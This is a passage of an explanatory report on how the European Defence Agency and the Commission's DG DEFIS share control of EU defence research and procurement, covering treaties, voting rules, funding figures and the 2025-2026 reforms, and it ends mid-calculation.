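# The European Defence Agency and the European Commission's DG DEFIS: who steers EU defence technology and AI

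## The two bodies and how they divide the work

The European Defence Agency (EDA, or the Agency) and the Directorate-General for Defence Industry and Space (DG DEFIS) are the two EU bodies that shape joint European work on military technology. The Agency, created in 2004, belongs to the member states. Their defence ministers direct it, and their ministries use it to compare what their armed forces lack and to run research and equipment projects together. DG DEFIS, created in 2020, is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It manages the defence programmes in the EU budget. The main one for research and development is the European Defence Fund (EDF, or the Fund), which pays companies and research institutes in different countries to develop military technology jointly.

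Political scientists call the Agency's arrangement intergovernmental because governments make the decisions, usually unanimously in defence. They call the Commission's arrangement supranational because common EU institutions make the decisions, while the Commission proposes and manages. These labels are roughly right, but governments also vote on the Fund's money, and the Agency now administers part of it.

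### Two treaties, two sets of powers

The split goes back to the EU's two founding treaties. The Treaty on European Union covers foreign, security and defence policy and leaves decisions to national governments. National security remains each state's sole responsibility (Article 4), and the Council, where national ministers meet, must decide common defence policy unanimously (Article 42). Governments kept this control because most member states rely on NATO for their defence, while Austria, Ireland and Malta are neutral. Article 42 protects both positions. Majority voting could commit a neutral state to a military policy that its constitution forbids. Governments also kept the cost of military operations out of the EU budget (Article 41).

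The Commission's powers come from the other treaty, on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the single market, industry and research. The Commission became involved in defence by treating military equipment, such as missiles, as industrial products with supply chains. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which set up the Fund, is based entirely on treaty articles about industrial competitiveness and research, none of which mentions defence. These articles grant ordinary EU powers, so the Commission proposed the law and the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted it together, with no national veto.

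The legislators justified the Fund in economic terms. Governments are almost the only customers for weapons and control their export, so firms cannot finance large development projects alone in the hope of finding buyers later. National requirements also differ, which duplicates work and raises costs. On this reasoning, EU money corrects a market failure and leaves defence policy with the member states. That reading of the treaties is defensible, but the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because whoever chooses which technologies to subsidise has some say over what armies can buy ten years later.

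### Who governs the Agency, and what it may do

The Agency's current statute is the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1835* (2015), which replaced earlier versions going back to the founding act of July 2004. Under it, the Agency identifies military requirements, promotes ways to meet them, supports joint research and helps to strengthen the defence industry, without affecting the member states' own powers over defence. Denmark was not a member in 2015 because of its opt-out from EU defence policy, but all 27 member states now belong to the Agency.

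*Council Decision defining the statute, seat and operational rules* (2015), which the Council of the European Union prepared for adoption that June, sets out the detailed rules. The Agency's decision-making body is the Steering Board, in which each participating state has one representative with authority to commit its government. The Board meets at the level of defence ministers, in principle at least twice a year. The Commission has a seat but no vote.

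Most Steering Board decisions need only a qualified majority, a vote weighted by number of states and by population. But if one government declares that it opposes a decision for "important and stated reasons of national policy", the vote does not take place. The matter can then go to the Council, which acts by unanimity. The Agency's general budget and the Council's guidelines for the Agency also require unanimity. In practice, a single government can therefore block almost any decision that binds all members.

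It cannot so easily stop a smaller group from going ahead. The statute provides for two kinds of joint project. In Category A, all participating states contribute unless they opt out, and the Steering Board must approve the project. In Category B, one or more states start a project and others may ask to join. It becomes an Agency project unless the Steering Board objects within a month, and the contributing states then settle its rules and budget among themselves. The Agency can manage a programme when member states ask it to, but it cannot make a ministry join one, buy the result or keep a spending promise.

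The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief (now Kaja Kallas), heads the Agency. The High Representative chairs the Steering Board, proposes the budget and recommends a candidate for Chief Executive, the official who runs the Agency day to day (now André Denk). The High Representative is also a Vice-President of the Commission, so Kallas sits in the college of commissioners to which DG DEFIS ultimately answers. Her two roles link the governments' defence body to the Commission, but she does not manage DG DEFIS, which reports to the Commissioner for Defence and Space. Andrius Kubilius has held that post since its creation in December 2024.

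### How the Commission came into defence, 2004–2020

In the early 2000s, governments decided that they needed a common body for armaments and military research, and they founded the Agency rather than extend the Commission's industrial powers. The Council created it through a joint action, a foreign-policy instrument that it adopted on its own authority. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 later wrote the Agency into the EU treaties.

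The Commission, meanwhile, worked through market law. Governments had long invoked a treaty exemption for essential security interests to keep arms contracts out of the single market. Two 2009 directives made that harder. Directive 2009/43 simplified the licensing of defence goods that move between member states, and Directive 2009/81 set common procedures for defence and security contracts. The directives gave the Commission rules to enforce but no money to spend on weapons research.

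Daniel Fiott's *The European Commission and the European Defence Agency* (2015) is still the clearest description of how the two bodies related before the Fund existed. It covers 1996 to 2013 and uses the concept of "mandate overlap", where two bodies have legitimate claims to the same field. The Agency worked ad hoc, project by project, while the Commission took a structural approach through the market. Fiott found evidence of rivalry, especially when member states chose one body or the other to secure their own interests.

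That last finding means governments are partly responsible for the rivalry, since a state that dislikes the answer it gets from one body can try the other. The legal texts also show the overlap. Under its statute, the Agency contributes to a competitive European defence equipment market "without prejudice to" the Commission's powers in that market. Fiott's study covers a period that ends before the Commission had its own defence research budget, so it cannot show how the relationship works once one side has far more money.

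In November 2016 the Commission proposed a defence fund in its European Defence Action Plan. Two trial programmes followed: the Preparatory Action on Defence Research, from 2017, and the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, which the Parliament and the Council approved in 2018 to cover the development stage. In 2020 the Commission moved defence industry and space from its general industry department to the new DG DEFIS. In 2021 the European Defence Fund merged the two trial programmes. On 30 June that year the Commission announced the Fund's first yearly programme, with 23 calls for proposals worth €1.2 billion (Agence Europe, *EU adopts first European Defence Fund annual work programme*).

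### From a military need to a grant

The process that leads from identifying a gap in Europe's armed forces to signing a grant moves back and forth between the two sides. The steps below follow the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), as amended in December 2025.

**Capability priorities.** Member states first agree, through the Agency, on what their forces lack, and the Capability Development Plan sets out the result. The latest revision, from 2023, contains 22 priorities, according to the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025*: 14 across the five military domains (land, sea, air, space and cyber) and eight for enabling functions that cut across them. Under Article 3 of the regulation, the joint work that the Fund supports must be "consistent with" these commonly agreed priorities. This requirement is fairly loose, because the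 priorities cover the whole range of military activity and the regulation does not rank them, so many projects would be consistent with at least one. Regional and international priorities, including NATO's, may also count as long as no member state is excluded.

DG DEFIS turns the priorities into a yearly work programme (Article 24), which details the research topics and types of project that the Fund will support, along with their budgets. The programme may describe what a system should be able to do, but must leave competing firms free to propose different solutions.

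**The committee vote.** To adopt the programme, the Commission needs the approval of a committee of member-state representatives. A Commission official chairs the committee but has no vote. Approval takes a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 states, together holding at least 65% of the EU's population. In many other fields of EU law, the Commission may go ahead if such a committee reaches no majority for or against a draft. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union removed that option for the Fund. Without a positive opinion, the Commission cannot adopt the programme and must amend its draft or take it to an appeal committee, also made up of member states. Thirteen states can therefore block a programme by withholding support, as can any four that together hold more than 35% of the population.

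The Agency attends this committee as an observer (Article 34) because the legislators wanted its expertise. It may give its views but has no vote, a position similar to the Commission's on the Steering Board. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, also assists the committee.

Governments vote in both systems, under much the same majority rule. In the committee, however, no single state can stop the vote by citing national policy, and the Commission always drafts the text. A government that wants a topic added has to persuade DG DEFIS to include it, or assemble a blocking minority and bargain. This drafting power is hard to measure from legal texts, but it is probably DG DEFIS's largest source of influence over the content of European defence research.

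The Commission then publishes calls for proposals. As a rule, applicants must form a consortium of at least three organisations from three different member states or associated countries, which now include Ukraine. Studies and disruptive technologies are exempt from the three-country rule. Outside countries generally may not control applicants unless the applicants' host government provides approved security guarantees.

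Governments also have some control over development work. Before the Fund will support a prototype, national authorities must document that at least two states intend to buy the product or use the technology. The Fund can pay up to 100% of the cost of research, but its basic rate for a prototype is 20%. Bonuses, such as those for involving smaller firms, can add up to 35 percentage points. The Fund would therefore contribute at most €55 million to a €100 million prototype, and governments or the companies would have to provide the remaining €45 million or more. A topic that DG DEFIS favours can get through the research stage and then stall if no ministry will pay for it.

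**Evaluation and award.** The Commission appoints independent experts to assess the proposals. Member states check the experts' security credentials, and the list of names stays secret. Of the six general award criteria, only one refers to the agreed military priorities, and it combines them with industrial autonomy. The others concern technical excellence, innovation, competitiveness, cross-border cooperation and the quality of the plan. As one would expect of a programme with an industrial legal basis, military need therefore has its influence mainly at an earlier stage, in the choice of topics. The Commission also screens proposals for ethical problems. It then submits the proposed awards to the same committee, so member states vote a second time before the Commission awards any grant.

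DG DEFIS normally manages the grants itself. In "substantiated cases" it may hand a project to another body, an arrangement the EU's financial rules call indirect management. The Commission does this through a contribution agreement, a contract under which it pays a body such as the Agency to carry out part of an EU programme. The Agency then supervises the project, but under the December 2025 text the Commission could not let it choose the grant winners.

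This arrangement has become routine. The European Defence Agency reports that the Commission has entrusted it with 42 Fund projects worth over €300 million in total. Most come from calls for innovative work by smaller companies and research organisations. In June 2025 the Agency and DG DEFIS signed a framework partnership agreement that sets general terms, so they no longer have to negotiate each yearly contribution agreement from scratch. On one larger project, a European command and control system, the Agency manages both the Commission's grant and the money that interested states pay in directly.

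Some of these steps are changing under amendments that negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on in May 2026. The amendments appear in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and the legislative tracker BILL's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry* lists them as adopted in November 2026. Work programmes can now cover several years, and the Commission can use indirect management more freely. One recital refers to evaluation and award procedures "under direct or indirect management", which suggests that bodies like the Agency could help to select projects as well as supervise them. Multiannual programmes, however, could give governments fewer occasions to reopen the choice of topics, because there would be fewer programmes to approve.

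### Comparing the money

The Fund began with €7.9 billion for 2021–2027, with €2.6 billion for research and €5.3 billion for development, according to Research Professional News' *Seven-year programme includes €2.6 billion for research*. That averages about €1.1 billion a year. Defence ministers approved a 2027 budget of €78 million for the Agency on 17 November 2026, 8.7% more than the year before, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026).

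€7.9 billion ÷ 7 ≈ €1.13 billion a year

€1.13 billion ÷ €78 million ≈ 14

The gap is wider on current figures. A February 2024 amendment raised the Fund's total to €9.453 billion, or €1.35 billion a year, about 17 times the Agency's budget.

Both ratios are misleading because the two budgets pay for different things. Most of the Fund goes out as grants. The Agency's general budget, to which states contribute in proportion to national income, covers staff, meetings, outside expertise and some activities that benefit all members. Joint projects have separate budgets, funded only by the participating states, which a comparison of headline budgets leaves out. At the end of 2025, the Agency had 52 joint research projects under way, worth about €298 million. That figure is the €788 million it reports for current and planned research, minus the €490 million still under negotiation. It also supported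 35 capability development projects worth €260 million, bringing the total to 87 projects worth about €558 million.

The €558 million is the total value of projects that run for several years, so it cannot be added directly to a yearly budget. If, for illustration, the average project lasts four years, the portfolio is worth about €140 million a year and the Agency's yearly total is around €218 million. The Fund would still be about six times larger. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the true figure depends on how long the projects last and how much of the portfolio the Commission pays for.

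The Agency expected national spending on defence research and development in the EU to reach €17 billion in 2025. The Fund's yearly average is about 8% of that. The Fund matters much more in the small part of defence research that countries carry out together. Collaborative spending on research and technology, the earlier stage of research and development, was only €359 million in 2023. The Agency projects that it will exceed €600 million by 2026, partly because of EU money.

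## The case for steering by member states through the Agency

Supporters of steering by the member states point out that the EU has no army. National governments recruit and pay the troops, buy their equipment and decide whether to send them into combat. If an operation goes wrong, a national minister has to explain it to a national parliament. On this view, the governments that carry these responsibilities should also decide what military technology Europe develops. According to the European Defence Agency's *Kallas presses EDA to move from support to leadership in EU defence* (2026), Jens Plötner, Germany's state secretary for defence, told the Agency's annual conference that January that hard core defence "will remain intergovernmental."

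The Agency's chief executive, Denk, bases the same case on ownership, writing in *The future of EU defence* (2026) that "the agency belongs to the Member States". Ministries finance it, and its Steering Board also meets at the level of national armaments, capability and research directors, so the officials who plan and buy equipment at home direct the joint work too. In September 2026 Denk told the EU Military Committee, which brings together the 27 national chiefs of defence, that "what we do here serves the Chiefs of Defence" (European Defence Agency, *EDA and EU Military Committee deepen cooperation as Agency's role expands*, 2026). The practical claim is that requirements should come from the people who will fight with the equipment.

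This is an argument for member states to steer together, rather than for each to go its own way. The European Defence Agency itself warns that higher national spending could deepen fragmentation unless governments coordinate more closely. At the January conference, High Representative Kallas went further. She said that "EDA needs to lead, not just facilitate," and told governments, "if you want a strong EDA, provide the necessary means."

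### Why governments resist a larger Commission role

Nicolai von Ondarza, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, gives three connected reasons why governments are reluctant to give up control of defence in a chapter of von Sydow and Kreilinger's *Who calls the shots?* (2026). First, defence is a "core state power" because organised force, like taxation, is part of what makes a state, and governments are especially unwilling to share it. Second, defence entered the EU as an intergovernmental policy that governments deliberately kept apart from economic integration. Third, most member states can cooperate elsewhere, so they have little reason to accept a loss of control in Brussels. Of the 27, 23 belong to NATO, and between 2014 and 2025 member states concluded more than 160 bilateral and small-group security agreements with one another.

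These reasons apply to every member state, but von Ondarza singles out the large ones, such as France and Germany, for pushing back strongly. Those two agree that member states should be in control, but they disagree about money. In IRIS's *Defence* (2025), Jean-Pierre Maulny, an analyst at the French think tank, points out that France wants a larger EU defence budget and joint borrowing, while Germany firmly opposes any increase in that budget. Maulny also argues that the Commission lacks the expertise of a state like France in defining military capabilities, managing research projects and controlling arms exports, a reason that has more to do with competence than sovereignty.

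The argument from core state power is stronger for the use of force than for the development of equipment. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that European integration could not take away the German parliament's power to decide on sending troops abroad. But according to von Ondarza's summary of the judgment, the court found the existing coordination and harmonisation of joint European arms procurement compatible with the constitution. To extend the argument from war to research, governments must also argue that the equipment they choose now limits what their forces can do later, and with whom. That is plausible for a missile system about to enter service, but much less so for early work on a sensor or an algorithm that may never reach an army.

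The claim about accountability also needs qualifying, because keeping decisions with governments does not by itself mean that parliaments scrutinise them. Many national parliaments vote on deployments. But in a separate chapter of von Sydow and Kreilinger's volume, Kreilinger finds that both the European Parliament and national parliaments have only a limited part in EU defence decisions. The example is SAFE, a scheme of €150 billion in EU loans for national defence spending.

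### The roadmap dispute of October 2025

In June 2025 the European Council, where the member states' leaders meet, asked the Commission and the High Representative for a plan to make Europe ready to defend itself by 2030, according to Agence Europe's *European Council invites European Commission and High Representative to present roadmap* (2025). At a meeting in Copenhagen on 29 August, several defence ministers recalled the Agency's "key role" as the established platform for cooperation between ministries, as the European Defence Agency's *Informal EU Defence Ministers meeting in Denmark* (2025) reports.

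Breaking Defense's *European Council vows to 'deliver at pace' defense readiness roadmap 2030* describes the roadmap that the Commission and the High Representative presented on 16 October. Governments would form "capability coalitions", each working on one priority area, and would make at least 40% of their defence purchases jointly by the end of 2027. The roadmap also contained four flagship projects: the European Drone Defence Initiative, Eastern Flank Watch, the European Air Shield and the European Space Shield. The drone and eastern flank projects were the most urgent and were due to reach initial capacity by the end of 2026. Member states would lead the flagships and settle the objectives, division of tasks and national funding "as they see fit".

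Observers disagreed about what the leaders did with this plan on 23 October. Cook (2025), in *EU leaders endorse a plan to ensure that Europe can defend itself*, wrote that they "endorsed" it, and Breaking Defense also reported that they had backed it. Maulny, in the IRIS analysis, saw a defeat for the Commission and summarised the result as "Intergovernmental: 1, Community: 0."

The conclusions that the European Council (2025) adopted that day make it possible to compare the two texts.

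| Roadmap, 16 October | Leaders' conclusions, 23 October |
|---|---|
| European Drone Defence Initiative and European Air Shield | Call for concrete projects on anti-drone and air defence; neither name appears |
| Eastern Flank Watch | Immediate threats on the eastern flank are a priority; the name does not appear |
| European Space Shield | Call for faster joint development and protection of space assets; the name does not appear |
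| Capability coalitions, with launch by mid-2026 | Governments should finish setting up coalitions by the end of 2025 and launch projects in the first half of 2026 |
| At least 40% joint procurement by the end of 2027 | Call for more joint procurement, with no figure |

The leaders mentioned the roadmap only in the phrase "further to the presentation by the Commission and the High Representative" and did not endorse it. They "welcomed" several other things in the same text, including the European Investment Bank's efforts on defence, so the cooler wording was probably deliberate. They then called for "Member State-led work" on all the priority areas with the Agency's support, assigned the Agency to prepare an annual report on defence readiness, and told the Council to strengthen the Agency.

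They did not reject the substance either. They confirmed the 2030 objective, which is what reports of an endorsement refer to, and covered the subject of every flagship. They also wanted governments to make full use of SAFE and the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), a €1.5 billion programme in the EU budget, and asked the Commission for new proposals on simplifying rules, military mobility and the transformation of the defence industry. The European Council thus left industry and the market with the Commission and placed military capabilities with governments and the Agency.

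Maulny is therefore right about the wording and about who received the new tasks, but "defeat" exaggerates how much the Commission had claimed. The Commission's roadmap already put member states in charge of the flagships. It was also doing what leaders had asked in June, as Maulny points out to those who accuse it of exceeding its powers. The Commission did lose the chance to define and name Europe's main capability projects.

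Eleven months later, on 28 September 2026, ministers returned to the same subjects when they adopted a list of the first five European Defence Projects of Common Interest under EDIP, according to the Council of the EU's *European defence industry* (2026). The projects cover drones, maritime and seabed defence, space, air and missile defence, and the eastern border, as The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security* (2026) reports, and all five can receive EDIP money. The Agency helped prepare such projects. In May, Denk said that it had aligned its working groups with the nine priority areas the leaders had agreed on, that this had led to project proposals, and that eight were then with the Commission, according to Gessant (2026), in *European Defence Agency aims to have complete picture of its strengthening*. Supporters of intergovernmental steering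 can reasonably prefer this sequence, in which national experts work on the proposals first and ministers approve the list, although the EU funding still runs through the Commission.

### Strengthening the Agency in 2025 and 2026

Defence ministers took up the leaders' request on 1 December 2025. The European Defence Agency's *EU Member States consider expanding EDA's role in defence cooperation* lists five lines of action they reviewed: expanding research and innovation, consolidating the Agency's central role in capability development, building up its capacity for joint purchases, giving it suitable staff and structures, and extending its partnerships with countries such as Ukraine, the UK and Canada. Ministers also discussed the more ambitious idea of making the Agency the "primary decision-making body for EU-level capability development".

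Denk had planned to bring ministers a clear path forward in March 2026, and they agreed on one on 12 May. According to the European Defence Agency, the plan has three steps over three years, and ministers endorsed only the first that day. That step concentrates on trials of new technology and on a procurement centre, where contract and armaments experts will manage several joint purchases at once. The centre will handle services and off-the-shelf equipment, and is meant to complement national procurement agencies and OCCAR, an organisation through which some European states manage joint armament programmes. Denk said member states would "remain firmly in the driving seat" under the plan.

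On 28 September the Steering Board approved the next phase, a decision the European Defence Agency's *Latest news* page lists as "EU Member States approve strengthening of EDA". According to *Kallas* (2026), a report by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna, the decision is meant to bring more joint procurement, a stronger focus on innovation and joint development of military capabilities.

There is no sign that ministers accepted the idea of a primary decision-making body. The May plan refers to the Agency's "central role in capability development", which is close to the wording of the original five lines, and Federalna mentions no new decision-making power in September. A work plan could hardly have created such a power, since only the Council can change the Agency's statute.

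Ministers already make the Agency's decisions, so the idea is less radical than it may seem. Giving the Steering Board the main say would have strengthened defence ministers against the Commission, and perhaps against the foreign ministers who dominate the Council's work on defence. It would not have allowed the Agency's staff to overrule a government.

The growth in resources is easier to establish. The Agency had 235 staff in December 2025, and according to Gessant, Denk expected 50 more by the end of 2026, an increase of about 21%. Nineteen of those posts came with the first step of the plan, and governments had decided on the rest earlier. The 2027 budget increase is about €6 million. The Agency's organisation is also changing. In October 2026 its website still listed a directorate for "Industry Synergies & Enablers". By December, its *Latest news* page showed one for "Procurement, Support,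 Industry & Interoperability" instead. The same page reported that six member states planned to use the Agency to jointly buy equipment for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

### The readiness report and the 2026 defence review

In October 2025 the leaders also asked the Agency to assess how well governments are doing in an Annual Defence Readiness Report, with support from the Commission and the High Representative. Kallas described the first edition as the Agency's work before ministers discussed it on 28 September 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Kallas, Avrupa'nın savunma kapasitesinde büyük açıklar olduğunu söyledi*. The report goes to the European Council, so the Agency's description of the gaps can influence what leaders ask for next.

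ntv's *Analyse offenbart Lücken in Verteidigungsfähigkeit der EU* (2026) reports that the Agency's analysis found considerable weaknesses in air defence, drones and ammunition stocks, and apparently too little commitment within the EU to closing them. According to Anadolu Ajansı, Kallas acknowledged that investment had risen to an average of 2.2% of GDP but said large gaps remained. The findings are evidence of the Agency's independence, since it criticised the governments that direct it, but they also weaken the case for relying on those governments to close the gaps.

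On 17 November ministers approved the 2026 Coordinated Annual Review on Defence, in which the Agency examines national defence plans for opportunities to cooperate. Nordic Defence Sector lists the eight opportunities they endorsed. Three are "strategic enablers", which support many kinds of operation: space-based early warning, strategic air transport and a secure defence cloud. The other five are cruise missiles, long-range rocket artillery, unmanned ground vehicles, protection against drones and long-range surface-to-air missiles.

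The review recommends that member states consider cooperating while they are still planning a capability, rather than after each has defined its own. By the later stage, ministries may already have fixed incompatible requirements, and at least one would have to change them for a joint project to proceed. The Agency is well placed to spot overlapping plans early because ministries share their plans with it. However, a minister can endorse all eight opportunities and still join none of the projects that follow.

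### Twenty years of tight control

Governments have not let the Agency steer since 2004, which raises the question of whether they believe it should. Von Ondarza concludes that it has given member states useful help but has not played a major role in EU defence decisions. Ministers sit on its board, whereas most EU agencies have officials on theirs, and the High Representative has little time to run it. Some governments may like the Agency because it cannot make them do anything. Von Ondarza's account gives this some support, because states that dislike the Commission's growing role regard the Agency as an alternative venue, and the October 2025 call to strengthen it can be read as a counterweight to the Commissioner for Defence and Space. The explanation also fits Fiott's earlier findings.

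The best reply is that the Agency lacked means, and that the 2026 reforms supply some. Its supporters can also point to cases where voluntary cooperation has made progress. Eighteen countries signed a letter of intent to cooperate on loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive onto it. According to Denk, the Agency helped to define specifications, gathered national requirements, consulted industry and prepared the case for a joint purchase. It also set up an online platform where governments can find partners. The Agency reports that within five months, 340 users from 26 member states and seven partner countries had posted more than 400 projects and over 50 capability needs. Relying on volunteers also has an advantage, because a ministry that has chosen a project and helped to write its requirements is more likely to buy the result than one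 that another institution has had to persuade.

Still, a letter of intent is not an order, and the number of listings on a platform is a poor guide to how many contracts follow. Voluntary cooperation also gives larger states more influence. According to the European Defence Agency, Joachim Pohlmann, who heads the Belgian defence minister's office, said at the January conference that smaller countries would still need to rely on the larger ones' willingness to work together. An expensive project can probably go ahead without Belgium, but the remaining states may be unable to afford it without France or Germany. In practice, the few states with large budgets and arms industries may therefore do the steering.

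The reforms leave this unchanged, along with the national veto and voluntary participation. The procurement centre may make joint purchases easier, but it focuses on services and existing equipment, so it has little influence over what Europe develops next. The third step of the plan is not due until 2028.

Von Ondarza also proposes giving defence ministers their own Council formation, which would need only a simple Council decision and no treaty change. They now meet under the Foreign Affairs Council, an arrangement that dates from when EU defence policy was mainly about crisis missions abroad. Von Ondarza further suggests that the Commissioner for Defence and Space could replace the High Representative as head of the Agency, which would link it to the Commission instead of setting the two in competition. Governments that value the Agency as a counterweight would have reason to object. But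 the change would be smaller than it sounds, because the High Representative already sits in the Commission and ministers would keep their votes.

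## The case for steering by the Commission and its Commissioner

The case for letting the Commission steer is that it has binding rules to enforce and money to offer. The Agency can show ministries where their plans overlap, but it has no such rules and little money of its own.

In his October 2024 written answers to the European Parliament's *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, Kubilius argued that governments prefer to support their own defence firms, so companies across the EU produce on a small and inefficient scale. He wrote that about 75% of EU defence purchases between Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and June 2023 came from outside the EU. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, reached a similar diagnosis in a 2024 report for the Commission, which Calle Håkansson of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs quotes in a chapter of von Sydow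 and Kreilinger's volume. Draghi found that the industry consists mainly of national firms in small home markets, lacks the scale it needs, and makes equipment that often does not work together.

Governments have a reason to keep buying weapons at home: domestic orders protect jobs and a national source of weapons, while all countries share the burden of the resulting higher prices and incompatible equipment. Market law and grants can change those incentives, but voluntary cooperation does not.

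*The European Defence Fund* (Haroche, 2018) recounts how the Agency and the Commission both tried to open up national arms markets in the 2000s. The Agency used non-binding codes of conduct, while the Commission took governments that overused the exemption for essential security interests to the EU's Court of Justice and won. The Commission could then credibly threaten other governments with legal action, and governments agreed to the 2009 procurement directive. However, governments still often invoke the exemption, and the directive has done little to open the market, according to *Un commissaire européen à la Défense* (Villafranca Izquierdo, 2025), an analysis for the Brussels peace research group GRIP.

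Funding has produced quicker results. After the invasion of Ukraine, the EU adopted a €500 million programme to expand ammunition production (ASAP) and a €310 million programme to encourage joint purchases (EDIRPA). Håkansson reports that by 2025 the EU could produce over 50% more artillery ammunition. National defence spending also rose over this period, so the programmes explain only part of the increase. Håkansson also cites recent research finding that fragmentation is less severe than it was, and thinks the Commission should now concentrate on production capacity, new technology and joint purchases of critical equipment.

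Majority voting may also protect smaller countries. In a voluntary project, a large state can leave. When the Commission designed the Fund's trial programme for development, it expected to lose the vote if only the main arms producers (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden) stood to benefit. It therefore proposed setting aside part of the budget for projects that included small firms from other countries, according to Haroche. Fiott (2025) reports that some smaller states still fear a more integrated market would leave a handful of large companies in control, and suspect that the Commission favours those companies.

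### What the Commissioner may do

The internal market commissioner oversaw DG DEFIS until 2024, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen created the post of Commissioner for Defence and Space. Commission officials had argued for a separate post years earlier. One told Haroche that "there is no country where the Foreign Minister is also Defence Minister", whereas the High Representative roughly combines the two roles.

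In a mission letter quoted in Agence Europe's *Andrius Kubilius, candidate-designate for first ever post of European Commissioner for Defence*, von der Leyen asked Kubilius to create a single market for defence products, encourage joint purchases of European equipment, strengthen the Fund and help conclude negotiations on EDIP, the new industry programme. He was also to lead work with the member states and NATO on proposing defence projects of common interest and on military mobility, which means making it easier to move troops and equipment across borders. The European Commission's *Andrius Kubilius* also lists protection against cyber and hybrid attacks. Most of these tasks concern what industry makes and how governments buy it.

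Kallas keeps the Agency and the EU's common security and defence policy, including its military missions. The mission letter also required Kubilius to write a white paper on the future of European defence with her. He reports to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology and security, although there had been speculation that he would report to Kallas as High Representative, according to OSW's *The New European Commission* (2024). Kallas leads four other commissioners, according to Agence Europe's *Five European Commissioners and High Representative should share foreign affairs and defence*, but is only expected to "work closely" with Kubilius. Disagreements between them therefore have to go to von der Leyen, who has no authority over the part of Kallas's job in which she answers to governments.

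At first, Kubilius was careful about the limits of the Commission's role. On the day of his nomination, he said that the EU was "not going to compete with NATO or the Member States" over defence or deterrence plans, but would help with resources. In his answers to Parliament, he called national sovereignty in defence "unquestioned" and wrote that the people who monitor threats and identify military needs must coordinate better with those who run the industrial programmes. In practice, that means closer links between DG DEFIS and both the Agency and the diplomatic service.

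By March 2026 Kubilius was using bolder language, telling an audience in Brussels that common defence was "an obligation enshrined in the Treaties" (Dell'Omodarme, 2026, *EU, Kubilius*). This is only partly right. Article 42 of the Treaty on European Union obliges member states to help one another if attacked, but it provides for a common defence only when the European Council unanimously decides on one.

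Some analysts objected to the title "defence commissioner". Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe, whom Villafranca Izquierdo quotes, warned that it would irritate national governments and provoke institutional power struggles, and suggested a title that referred to industrial strategy. Villafranca Izquierdo sees the title as a communication strategy, meant to set a precedent so that governments gradually accept a Commission mandate for defence. So far the post has probably given Kubilius less power than the title suggests. Von der Leyen announced the Commission's rearmament plan herself in March 2025, and she and Kallas presented the white paper, so a stronger Commission could strengthen its president rather than its defence commissioner.

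### Influence through money

"Every time the EU budget is involved, the Commission has the upper hand," one person told Haroche, who interviewed 23 officials, politicians and industry representatives in 2017 and 2018. National defence officials were not used to this. When they first met to discuss the trial programme for development, some asked when the Commission's staff would leave the room.

The sums have since grown enormously, but the Commission does not control all of them equally.

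| Source of money | Amount | Form | What the Commission can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDIP | €1.5 billion until the end of 2027 | Mainly grants | Cooperation between states, for joint purchases |
| SAFE | €150 billion | Loans to governments | A national plan that it assesses before lending |
| Relaxed EU deficit rules | About €650 billion, by the Commission's estimate | National spending | Very little about what governments buy |
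| 2028–2034 budget proposal | €131 billion for defence, security and space | EU budget | Depends on laws still under negotiation |

EDIP, the European Defence Industry Programme, continues the work of the two emergency programmes until the next long-term budget starts in 2028. The Commission's proposal covered joint purchasing, factory expansion, supply chain security, the integration of Ukraine's arms industry and the governance of EU industrial policy. Fiott considered it the proposal with the greatest potential for real cooperation, because states would have to work in groups to receive the money. But its budget of €750 million a year equals only about 0.2% of the €326 billion that member states spent on defence in 2024.

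SAFE is a hundred times larger. Through it, the Commission borrows on the markets and lends to governments for defence purchases. Fiott doubted in April 2025 that many governments would apply, since they were used to grants and might not want to show the Commission their plans. Germany could also borrow more cheaply on its own, at 2.68% compared with a eurozone ten-year rate of 3.22%. But 19 member states joined and took up the full amount, according to Håkansson. They must repay the loans from national budgets, so SAFE gives the Commission some say over spending that governments will eventually pay for themselves.

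The EU adopted SAFE under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency provision that lets the Council approve a Commission proposal without the European Parliament's consent. This saved time, but it left out the Parliament's elected members, whose role in making decisions is one of the main advantages that supporters of supranational decisions usually claim. Håkansson asks what precedent this sets for later EU action in defence.

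The Commission has the least control over the largest sum, which is the extra defence spending allowed under the relaxed deficit rules. Governments may spend up to 1.5% of GDP more on defence without breaching EU limits. Eighteen had asked for this freedom by July 2025, as Villafranca Izquierdo notes, but the Commission cannot make them use it. Fiott warns that they could spend the extra money on separate national programmes or on equipment from outside the EU, which would worsen the fragmentation the Commission wants to reduce. The Commission's influence seems to depend more on how much money it can withhold than on how much it announces.

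### The fight over the 2028–2034 budget

The Commission's budget proposal of July 2025 would change that balance. It would provide €131 billion for defence, security and space, about five times the current amount according to Håkansson. That averages €18.7 billion a year, compared with about €1.35 billion a year for the European Defence Fund alone. The Commission also proposed a European Competitiveness Fund with its own defence research programme, which would replace the 2021 regulation behind the European Defence Fund.

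Governments want a smaller overall budget. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings as President of the European Council, presented a compromise (European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026)). It would cap the total at €1.78 trillion, €204 billion below the Commission's plan (The Brussels Times' *EUCO President Costa wants to cut EU budget by over €200 billion* (2026)). Defence funding would still grow by 232% compared with 2021–2027 (The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026)). That is 3.32 times the current amount, which can be roughly compared with the Commission's proposal.

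€131 billion ÷ 5 ≈ €26 billion

€26 billion × 3.32 ≈ €87 billion

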